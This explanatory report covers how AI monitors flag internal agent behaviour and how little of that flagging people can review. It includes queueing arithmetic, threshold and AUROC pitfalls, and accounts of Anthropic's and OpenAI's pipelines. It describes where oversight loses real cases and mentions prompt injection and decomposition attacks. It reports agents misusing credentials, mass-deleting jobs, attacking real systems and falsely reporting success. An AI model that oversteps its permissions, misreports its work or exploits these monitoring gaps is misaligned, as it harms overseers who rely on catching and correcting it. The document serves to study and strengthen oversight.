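# When AI monitors flag more suspicious cases than people can resolve

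## What is the problem of unresolved flags?

AI companies now do much of their own engineering and research with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. The agents do far more than employees can review, so the companies use monitors, which are AI models or programs that read the record of another AI system's behaviour and score it for signs of trouble. If the score is high enough, the monitor raises a flag to mark the behaviour as suspicious, and a person must then judge whether anything is wrong.

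AI monitors raise more flags than people can review. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gets roughly 100,000 flags a week, and people review about 50 of them. A more sensitive monitor would catch more misbehaviour but also raise more false alarms. Whether it would make anyone safer depends on what happens to the flags it raises.

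### The path of a flag

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent lacks permission to change a shared file, so it logs in with a colleague's password that it found in a settings file and finishes the job. This example is invented but plausible, since Anthropic reported in its February 2026 Risk Report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

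The transcript (some papers say "trajectory") is the full record of the run, with its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. The monitor reads the transcript and gives it a score, say 70 out of 100 for the password case. It raises a flag if the score is above a threshold the company has chosen. A threshold of 60 would lead the monitor to flag the password case, but at 80 it would raise no flag and nobody would be told about the case.

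A second automated step, the filter, then discards or ranks flags before a person sees them. In the system Anthropic described, one Claude model discarded common kinds of false alarm and a summarising tool condensed the rest. The remaining flags wait in a queue until a reviewer reads the summary or the transcript and decides whether the case is harmless or somebody should act.

Every step can lose a real case. If a monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts and the filter keeps 90% of those, about 81% reach the queue, and a reviewer may still misjudge some of them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises company reporting because a figure for how often the monitor flags a staged attack reveals little about how often that attack reaches a person.

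GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, calls the review "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. Other systems use an approval gate, where the agent asks a user for permission before it runs a command. Reviewers can wrongly dismiss a flag that points to a real problem, and users at a gate can wrongly allow a dangerous action.

### Reviewing a flag and resolving it

Reviewing a flag only requires looking at it. Resolving it also requires establishing what happened and deciding what to do, which can take far longer. In the password case, a reviewer can see within minutes that the agent logged in as someone else. But someone still has to ask other people and check other records to find out whether the colleague had agreed to share the password, whether the agent changed anything besides the one file, and whether other agents have been doing the same. No one can choose between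 a new password, tighter permissions and a change to the model's training until those questions are answered.

Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. They propose a measure that adds up the delays from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy.

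Reviewing a flag does not always resolve it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates AI checks on US food-assistance payments, assumes that 80% of flags point to a real error and that reviewers get 80% of the real errors they examine corrected. Under these assumptions, of every 100 flags reviewed, 20 are false, 64 lead to a correction, and 16 point to real errors that remain uncorrected. These uncorrected errors are easy to overlook when a company reports only how many flags its staff have reviewed.

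Anthropic says its staff weigh several factors when deciding how much effort to put into investigating an odd behaviour. They are more likely to build a team around a major problem, and less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. The company had not evaluated how well such investigations catch a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it warned that they might miss subtle cases. Evidence that monitors reliably flag harmful behaviour is not evidence that people then handle the flags properly, or vice versa. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators inside the companies check both.

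### How good is a flag?

Four quantities describe how well a monitor sorts transcripts.

- Sensitivity is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags. Machine-learning papers call it "recall" or "true-positive rate".
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly bad, whatever the monitor does.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad.

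An invented batch of 1,000 transcripts shows how they fit together.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 transcripts, 10 are bad, a prevalence of 1%. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 bad transcripts, a sensitivity of 90%, and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. As a result, only 9 of the 108 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of one in twelve. The reviewer, who sees only the flagged transcripts, reads eleven harmless ones for every bad one. That ratio would be higher if misbehaviour were rarer.

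Lowering the threshold might catch the tenth bad transcript, but it would also flag more of the 891 harmless ones, because the true and false positive rates rise together. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, while a better monitor can reduce one without increasing the other.

The table also depends on someone knowing which cases are "truly bad". In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three simulated reviewers, language models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, label the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, and Turan had picked many of the actions because they were hard to judge. Still, reviewers may disagree about whether a flag is a false alarm or a real finding.

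### Crowding out and rubber-stamping

Review capacity is the number of flags that the available people can properly examine in a given time. Suppose it is 27 for the batch above, a quarter of the flags. If the reviewers take the flags in no particular order, they will on average reach about two of the nine bad transcripts before the next batch arrives. Crowding out is the loss of review time to harmless flags. Here it leaves the other seven bad transcripts waiting, however carefully the reviewers examine each case.

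A sudden surge of flags makes the problem worse. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that raises 5,000 flags at a company whose staff get through about 50 a week. Clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. They grant that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough.

Reviewers who work faster risk rubber-stamping, which means approving, accepting or dismissing a case without examining it. Turan describes two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. Guard A sends its reviewer five actions a day, and the reviewer reads all of them. Guard B, which most people would call safer, sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, Guard B's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and a malicious action late in the stream goes through.

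*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this with two known tendencies. In approval fatigue, people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. In automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. At an approval gate, people end up approving a dangerous action without really considering it. In a queue of flags, the more likely result is that a reviewer who has closed two hundred cases as harmless wrongly closes the next one too.

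Crowding out and rubber-stamping can make each other worse, since a long queue gives reviewers a reason to hurry. Crowding out produces a visible backlog, but a team that rubber-stamps may have no backlog and a decision on file for every case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends several measures of reviewers' work that would help to tell the two problems apart. The age of the queue would reveal crowding out, while rubber-stamping would show up in the time reviewers spend on each case and the share of deliberately planted errors they catch. The two problems also need different remedies, because hiring more reviewers shortens a queue but does not by itself make it easier to read the hundredth harmless flag attentively.

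Both harms are still largely suspicions in AI oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the industry's own evidence as a sign that approval of each action is already under strain. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in real work. Most earlier work consists of conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

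### Why compare it with medicine?

Doctors have used sensitive tests for decades, often on people who are mostly healthy. Medical researchers have measured the further tests, treatments and costs that follow a positive result, and whether patients ended up better off. Four terms from medical testing recur below.

An incidental finding is an abnormality that a medical test reveals but nobody was looking for. A cascade is the chain of further tests, referrals and treatments that one finding sets off. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm. In medicine and security, flags are called alerts. Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts among people who receive many of them, most of them inconsequential.

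*Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) gives an example of a cascade of medical tests. A doctor hears a heart murmur in a healthy 30-year-old man at a yearly check-up and orders an ultrasound of his heart. The ultrasound suggests high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The man sees a cardiologist and then goes into hospital, where doctors pass a catheter into his heart and find that the pressure is normal. Each step was a sensible response to the one before. Ganguli attributes such cascades largely to the fear of missing something serious, and a reviewer looking at an AI agent's unexplained login has the same fear.

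If flags on AI agents set off cascades of follow-up work too, a count of flags understates crowding out, because a single flag can take days to investigate. Overdiagnosis also has a plausible counterpart, in which a monitor correctly flags a violation that would never have caused harm. The agent in the password case did break a rule, but perhaps no harm would have come of it. A more accurate monitor would still flag such cases, and people would still have to investigate them.

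### The case for flagging more anyway

One missed case could do far more harm than thousands of pointless reviews, each of which takes an employee some minutes. The missed case might be an agent that tampers with the training of the next model, or with the tests that should reveal misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues fear a cycle in which each misaligned model helps to build a more capable misaligned successor.

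Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm and 50 to a catastrophic action that slips through. With those penalties, reviewing flags is worthwhile if at least one in 50 is truly bad, and the flags in the table above are well over that threshold at one in twelve. On Turan's set of hard cases, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. The figure of 50 is Turan's choice. Someone who worries about sabotaged training could defend 10,000, and would then want people to review flags even if only one in 10,000 were truly bad.

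A company also doesn't have to read every flag it collects. It can rank them, read the highest-ranked first, and keep the rest in case a later incident gives it a reason to check them. On this view, a sensitive monitor with many unread flags is better than a less sensitive one that never recorded the relevant case.

This is a strong argument about the harm a missed case can do. It also assumes that the ranking puts the serious cases near the top and that people really examine what reaches them. Turan's simulation relaxes the second assumption by giving the guard a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and steadily less so afterwards. When the guard sent that reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of all actions, 42% of the dangerous ones did. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the result shows that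 more review can backfire, but not that it does in practice. The result also gives little support for a monitor that rarely flags anything, since the best policy still sent most actions to a person. But two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous. In an ordinary week of coding, nearly all actions would be harmless, and the reviewer could be worn out long before a dangerous one arrived.

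## How many flags does a sensitive monitor produce, and how many can people clear?

In an ordinary week nearly every transcript is harmless, so the number of flags depends mainly on how often the monitor errs on harmless ones. The positive predictive value follows from the other three quantities:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

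The numerator is the share of all transcripts that are bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, of which 10 are bad. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, figures that would look good in a published test. It flags 9 of the 10 bad transcripts and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, a week's work for about 42 full-time reviewers.

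A stricter threshold might lower the sensitivity to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%. The monitor then raises 6 true flags and about 100 false ones. Reviewing all 106 takes about 18 hours, and about one in 18 flags is correct. The company misses three more bad transcripts a week but needs half a reviewer instead of 42.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends choosing a threshold and then converting its rates into an expected number of cases in this way, because a percentage alone does not show how much work people will face.

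Published tests usually contain a far higher share of misbehaviour than this example. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors on agents that go rogue partway through a task, 8.1% of the runs are bad. The best monitor, a language model acting as judge, catches 95.4% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the good ones, so about 60% of its flags are correct. If it read a million transcripts a week and 10 were bad, it would raise about 56,000 flags a week, and about one in 5,900 would be correct.

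*PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a similar prevalence of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if at least 70% of its flags are correct and it misses at most a quarter of the bad cases. A monitor that just meets both conditions can wrongly flag almost 3% of harmless cases when 8% of cases are bad, but only about three harmless transcripts in a million when 10 in a million are bad.

### Random and ranked review

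If people can review only 100 flags a week and pick them at random, they find 0.09 bad transcripts a week with the lenient threshold, or one every eleven weeks. With the strict threshold they find 5.7 a week, about 60 times as many, because a larger share of the flags are bad transcripts.

Ranking the flags by score removes that advantage. If the two settings are thresholds on the same monitor, the 106 highest-scoring flags under the lenient threshold are the same flags the strict one produces. Reviewers who check the top 100 find about 5.7 bad transcripts with either threshold. The lenient threshold requires no extra review time, and it leaves another 9,900 flags on file, including three that correctly identify bad transcripts.

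The monitor's usefulness then depends on how many bad transcripts it places in the top 100. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways of finding agents that report success on a task they have failed. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language-model judge. Another approach is to train a separate model to pick out likely false alarms, as in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026). But a monitor that outputs only yes or no can't rank transcripts, and ranking helps little if thousands of them share the top score.

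### Waiting times and backlogs

Flags may wait a long time even when reviewers can, on average, clear them faster than they arrive. The simplest model in queueing theory has a single server, here the review team, which takes flags in order of arrival. Flags arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, and the team clears an average of μ a week while it has flags to review. If λ is below μ, a flag takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) weeks from its arrival to the end of its review.

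With a capacity of μ = 100 flags a week:

| Flags arriving per week (λ) | Average time to finish a flag | Average number of unfinished flags |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 week (about 17 hours) | 9 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | no stable average | grows by about 10 a week |

For a team that can review 100 flags a week, a 10% increase from 90 flags a week to 99 makes the average time to resolve a flag ten times as long. Flags arrive unevenly, and the team cannot save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. With ten reviews a week to spare, it clears a surge of 20 extra flags in about two weeks. With one to spare, it needs about 20 weeks, and another surge will probably arrive before it finishes.

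At 110 flags a week, the team never catches up. After a year, about 520 flags are waiting, and a new one waits more than five weeks for review. The strict threshold in the example has the same problem, since it produces 106 flags a week and the team can review 100. If the team insists on clearing every flag, its backlog grows by about 300 a year, and the lenient threshold would add almost that many in five hours.

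*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes are costly, concludes that if demand for review grows at a steady rate and capacity doesn't grow, the share of cases admitted to review has to shrink towards zero at the same rate. A company whose agents double their output every year would have to halve its monitor's false-positive rate every year just to keep the queue from growing. Otherwise it must hire more reviewers, ration review in some other way, or accept the backlog.

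For actions that wait for approval, the delay itself can make review ineffective. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, models a queue with several reviewers and finds the same steep rise in waiting times near full capacity. It treats review as ineffective if the average wait is longer than the time during which someone can still undo the action, even if the queue is stable. *SARC* therefore requires the system to refuse an action when nobody answers in time. In its example, the system rejects a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager responds within ten minutes.

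That safeguard works only at an approval gate. In offline review, any damage can spread while the flag waits.

### Setting the threshold from review capacity

A company can also start with the number of flags its staff can review and work out the false-positive rate from that. If staff can review 100 flags a week and the company's agents produce a million transcripts a week, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.01%. To set the threshold, staff run the monitor on a large sample of transcripts they believe are harmless and choose the score that only 0.01% of them exceed. They might aim for 90 flags a week instead of 100 to keep waits short. They don't need to know how common misbehaviour is, because harmless transcripts make up nearly all of the queue.

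In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue that review capacity determines the false-positive rate a company can tolerate, which they call the budget. They argue that the best monitor is the one that catches the most misuse within that budget, and they evaluate monitors this way. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts written by a language model and covers two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection attack, a web page, email or other tool result contains an instruction meant to hijack the agent.

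With a budget of 10%, most of their monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the decomposition attacks. For the company in the example, that budget means 100,000 false flags a week. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), on detecting attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, uses budgets of 5% and 1%, but even 1% would give the company 10,000 false flags a week. If people had to read every flag, the company would need a smaller budget, and a monitor can't catch more cases when its budget shrinks. The published detection rates are therefore the most the company could expect from the same monitors. A filter would let the company use a larger budget, but the company would miss any real cases the filter discarded.

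Setting a threshold for a small budget also takes a lot of data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps to a 5% budget. If staff set the threshold at the highest score in their sample, it will be too low if the sample contains none of the highest-scoring 5% of harmless cases. With 59 cases, the chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. By the same formula, a budget of 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23 cases, too few for the procedure to set a threshold.

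A properly chosen threshold can still fail when the cases change. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20%. A team staffed for the planned rate would have faced about twice as many false alarms.

Pramod and colleagues found a similar problem with agents that refuse. They rewrote harmful transcripts so that the agent declined instead of taking its first harmful action. Even when instructed to judge the agent's actions, monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models, against a budget of 10%. A company whose agents often refuse suspicious requests would get many more false flags than a sample of routine work suggests.

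### Why an average over all thresholds misleads

Papers often summarise a monitor's performance with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A monitor that guesses at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

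A company with a budget of 0.01% uses only the leftmost ten-thousandth of the ROC curve. If one monitor catches 90% of the bad cases within that budget and another catches none, but their curves are identical everywhere else, their AUROCs differ by less than 0.0001.

Gao tested monitors that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction, but at the threshold for a 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. Part of the gap between these two results arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the budget applies to cases of ten attempts each. The test also had two fewer bad cases than the planned minimum.

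The monitors did better on two other tests. At the 5% budget, they caught 64% of high-stakes requests (AUROC 0.957) and 72% of the cases where a model would refuse (AUROC 0.935). That makes them useful, but the high-stakes monitor still missed over a third of its targets, more than its AUROC might suggest.

AUROC and the share of target cases caught at a fixed budget can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory run, Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% budget it caught 81% of the target cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A company that chose between the two monitors by AUROC would have picked the worse one for a 10% budget. The same approach failed at a 5% budget, so it is not reliable.

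*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this by plotting the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measuring the area only between 0.1% and 10%. This gives low rates much more weight, but even 0.1% is ten times the budget in the example.

### The saturation floor

Some monitors have no threshold that fits a small review budget. Suppose a monitor scores transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives 0.5% of harmless ones a 10. The strictest threshold that flags anything flags every 10. With a million harmless transcripts a week, that produces about 5,000 false flags, and the company can get fewer only by flagging nothing. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum the saturation floor.

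Ranking cannot get around the floor, because it cannot order transcripts that have the same score. If all nine bad transcripts that the monitor catches also score 10, reviewers who pick 100 transcripts from the top group each week will find 0.18 bad ones on average.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a high floor. Four of the prompted monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested on decomposition attacks had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.93 but gave their top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless transcripts, so none of the four could meet a 10% budget. At a 2% budget, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack on the study's principal model had no usable threshold.

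Coarse scores can make a monitor miss attacks even without a floor. Claude Haiku 4.5, monitoring a quarter of the decomposition transcripts, gave each message a single whole-number score. A threshold of 9 flagged almost 14% of harmless transcripts, which was over budget, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. There was no usable threshold in between, so the monitor had to use 10 and caught only 55% of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave whole numbers but caught 97%, so the effect depends on where a model's scores fall.

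*PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns when an agent is likely to fail its task, ran into the same limit. With false alarms capped at 10%, 25 of its 48 runs raised no alert on any test transcript. In those runs, successful agents reached the highest risk level so often that only a threshold above that level could meet the cap. A monitor that never raises an alert has a false-positive rate of zero, so reporting that rate without the monitor's sensitivity is misleading.

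Changing what the monitor is asked to judge can remove the floor. In the prompt injection tests, every transcript contained the malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignored it. A monitor that judged the conversation as a whole gave at least 63% of the harmless transcripts its top score. When Pramod and colleagues told it to judge only what the agent did, its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.985 and it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% budget, which no change of threshold could have achieved.

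### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes 10 bad transcripts in a million, but a real company does not know its true number. The table below varies the prevalence and keeps the lenient monitor's 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate.

| Bad transcripts per million | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
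| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The workload barely changes over the last three rows, but the value of a review changes almost a hundredfold. Staff could not use the number of flags to distinguish the last two rows, because the difference is about 80 flags a week and chance alone makes a weekly count of 10,000 vary by about 100.

Jarmak advises companies to review some unflagged transcripts as well, to estimate what the monitor misses, and to deliberately include the kinds of case where it is likely to fail. This is more practical than a purely random sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one transcript in 100,000 is bad, people would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no bad ones, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

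Flags also come in related groups. When a monitor scores every step of a task, a small error rate per step adds up. Gao gives the example of a 5% false-positive rate per step, which becomes 40% per task over ten independent steps. Real steps are not independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for agents about to leak information, with a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless steps. If errors had been independent, 69% of the runs would have had at least one flag, but only 59% did because flags clustered in the same runs.

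Clustering can make the reviewers' work easier or harder. If 90 flags a week come from nine faulty tools, a reviewer who recognises the pattern has nine cases to resolve. But if the reviewer takes the flags one by one, clustering makes the delays longer than in the simple queue. At 90 flags a week, the average time from flag to resolution rises from 0.1 weeks to 0.55 when flags arrive in batches of ten, because most flags have to wait for others in the same batch.

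Finally, the queue formula treats every review as equally good. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when an AI system should pass a case to a person, assumes perfect human accuracy and leaves fatigue for later research. In Turan's simulation, where reviewers tire, the best possible policy let through 22% of dangerous actions with a reviewer who stayed reliable for 50 cases, and 56% with one who stayed reliable for only 10. If a team reads faster to clear a growing backlog, μ rises and waiting times fall, but the team misses more of the bad cases.

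## How do AI companies get from thousands of flags to a few human reviews?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies GovAI knew to have published information about their offline monitoring. At both companies, about 50 cases a week reach people. Software discards or passes over nearly everything else, so neither company has the overflowing human queue in the last section's example. However, software also makes almost all the decisions about which flags matter.

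### Anthropic's pipeline in February 2026

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes four steps between a coding agent's action and a human reader.

1. A monitor built on the model Claude Opus 4.5 checks at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries out for over 90% of employees. It raises about 10,000 flags a week.
2. A filter built on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discards common kinds of false alarm.
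3. A summarising tool condenses the remaining transcripts and then condenses its own summaries.
4. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

In the last section's example, reading all 10,000 flagged transcripts would take 42 full-time reviewers, but reading 20 takes less than half a day. So the researcher reads about one full transcript for every 500 flags and relies on summaries for the rest. A summary can be accurate and still leave out what matters. In the password case, it might report only that the agent "resolved a permissions problem and fixed the test".

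When the monitor checks an action, it also reads everything the agent did earlier in the run, so checking 10% of actions covers more than 10% of them. Suppose each action has an independent 10% chance of being checked. If ten more actions follow a bad one, the chance that at least one check covers it is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%, but if the bad action is the last in the run, the chance is only 10%. Employees also see many commands before the commands run, but Anthropic considers that review weak.

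Anthropic tested the monitor on four sets of staged misbehaviour.

| Test transcripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by research trainees with Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
| Real runs that staff edited by hand to include sabotage | 5 | 100% |

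The most realistic test is also the smallest, with only five cases. The monitor caught all five, but one that catches only 55% of such cases would still do so about one time in 20. The 37 simple attacks came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model about a year older than the agents the monitor was watching.

Anthropic called this an early pilot evaluation, and it did not test the filter. So 91% is the most that could reach the researcher in the first test, and the true share depends on how many real cases the filter discards. Anthropic also reported that neither the monitor nor employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the filter was to keep such an action for review.

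### More monitoring and ten times the flags

By April 2026, Anthropic had moved to two monitors. The first reads only the agent's latest output, including its written reasoning. The second checks whatever the first flags, and also reads everything that came before that output. Each monitor has its own filter and summariser. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the August edition of the Risk Report kept that number. It lists how much of each type of internal traffic the monitors check.

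| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Latest output | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Latest output | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Output and what came before | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Output and what came before | 0.2% |
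| All other traffic | Output and what came before | 0.02%, inconsistently |

By the same calculation as before, the second monitor has a 96% chance of checking a bad action followed by ten others if the sampling rate is 25%, and about a 2% chance if the rate is 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

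Human review has not kept pace with the number of flags. People went from reading 20 transcripts a week to reading 50, while flags rose from about 10,000 to the roughly 100,000 that Pistillo and colleagues report. As a result, people went from reading one transcript for every 500 flags to one for every 2,000.

Wider coverage is one reason for the increase, and more sensitive monitoring may be another. Anthropic changed the second monitor so that it reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Its sensitivity rose from 92% to 100% on synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour, and from 70% to 93% on 69 transcripts in which the model Claude Mythos Preview had completed a harmful side task. Over the same period, the share of ordinary internal traffic that the monitor flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The two traffic figures come from different stages of the model's internal use, so the change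 in the monitor may not account for the whole increase. Still, more than three times as many flags for the same amount of traffic is what the last section's arithmetic would suggest. With only 50 human reviews a week, the filter and the summariser had to handle nearly all the extra flags.

### What the filter discards

The second monitor's filter discards 95% of its flags. If filtering discarded the same share of all 100,000 weekly flags, 5,000 would remain, and people would read 50 of them. The filter would cut the number of flags by a factor of 20, and the summariser, which picks out the actions that look most concerning, would cut it by a further factor of 100. A company that tested only the filter would therefore miss the step that cuts the number by the larger factor.

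Anthropic has published one small test of this second stage. Staff took five transcripts of attacks that people had staged in an internal exercise and planted them in a day's traffic. The pipeline surfaced four. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test for the other monitor's second stage, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new versions miss.

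Filtering flagged cases can leave out real incidents. Mythos Preview twice mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage surfaced neither. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage focuses on routes to catastrophe. But the company considers the deletions clear violations of what the user wanted and thinks the pipeline should surface them.

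The pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took during internal use, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had detected in any other way. A researcher who read 50 random transcripts from all traffic would have been very unlikely to find them.

### OpenAI's account

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from five months of monitoring tens of millions of internal coding transcripts, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly and consistently pursues its own goals.

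A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on at most one transcript in 20,000, or 0.005%. That is half the 0.01% rate that the company in the last section's example could handle, and the rate for ordinary work must be lower, since many of the alerts came from tests. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI monitors almost all of its internal coding traffic, about 99.9%.

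OpenAI could have reached such a low rate with a very accurate monitor or with a very strict threshold for "moderate". The number of alerts doesn't show which, and it excludes whatever the monitor rated as less severe. As evidence that the monitor is sensitive, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, along with others that might have escaped notice. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor could flag every case employees report and still miss all subtle misbehaviour.

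The figures also predate July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Two searches of old transcripts

Companies also search stored transcripts when they suspect that something went wrong. Two searches by Anthropic left very different amounts of material to examine more closely.

The larger one began after Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

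Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

People could not have done the second scan, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one full-time reviewer more than 700 years. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. With misbehaviour this rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% in the second scan would have left people about 920 harmless transcripts to read.

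The search found all four known incidents again, which is useful but limited evidence that it works. A search that catches only about half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The first scan also selected transcripts by signs of internet access, so the result is weak evidence about misbehaviour that never involved the internet.

The other search was for biological misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, a faulty setting left contractors at Anthropic's data vendors without the filters that block dangerous biological content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off the record of flags, so Anthropic had to search the stored conversations.

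Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the human users had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Only 62 were unrelated to deliberate attack testing, few enough for one person to read in about ten hours. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

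Both searches covered a huge number of conversations, but one left 9.2 million transcripts for a second scan and the other left 62. The first scan for internet access looked for a sign that also appears in a lot of harmless work. The contractor check asked a capable model a narrow question about content that few people have an innocent reason to write, and counted only high-risk answers. Internal monitoring of agents is harder to narrow like this, because a misaligned agent could do harm through the same edits and commands it uses for ordinary work.

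A short list is easy to review, but reviewers can't tell from its length how many real cases it leaves out. Anthropic's case for the contractor check relies partly on the assumption that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, which would give the model many chances to raise a flag.

### How losses multiply

Take an invented pipeline in which the monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts, the filter and summariser pass on 70% of those, and the reviewer recognises 80% of what arrives. The overall sensitivity is

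0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50

Of 100 bad transcripts, the monitor flags 90, about 63 reach the reviewer, and the reviewer recognises about 50.

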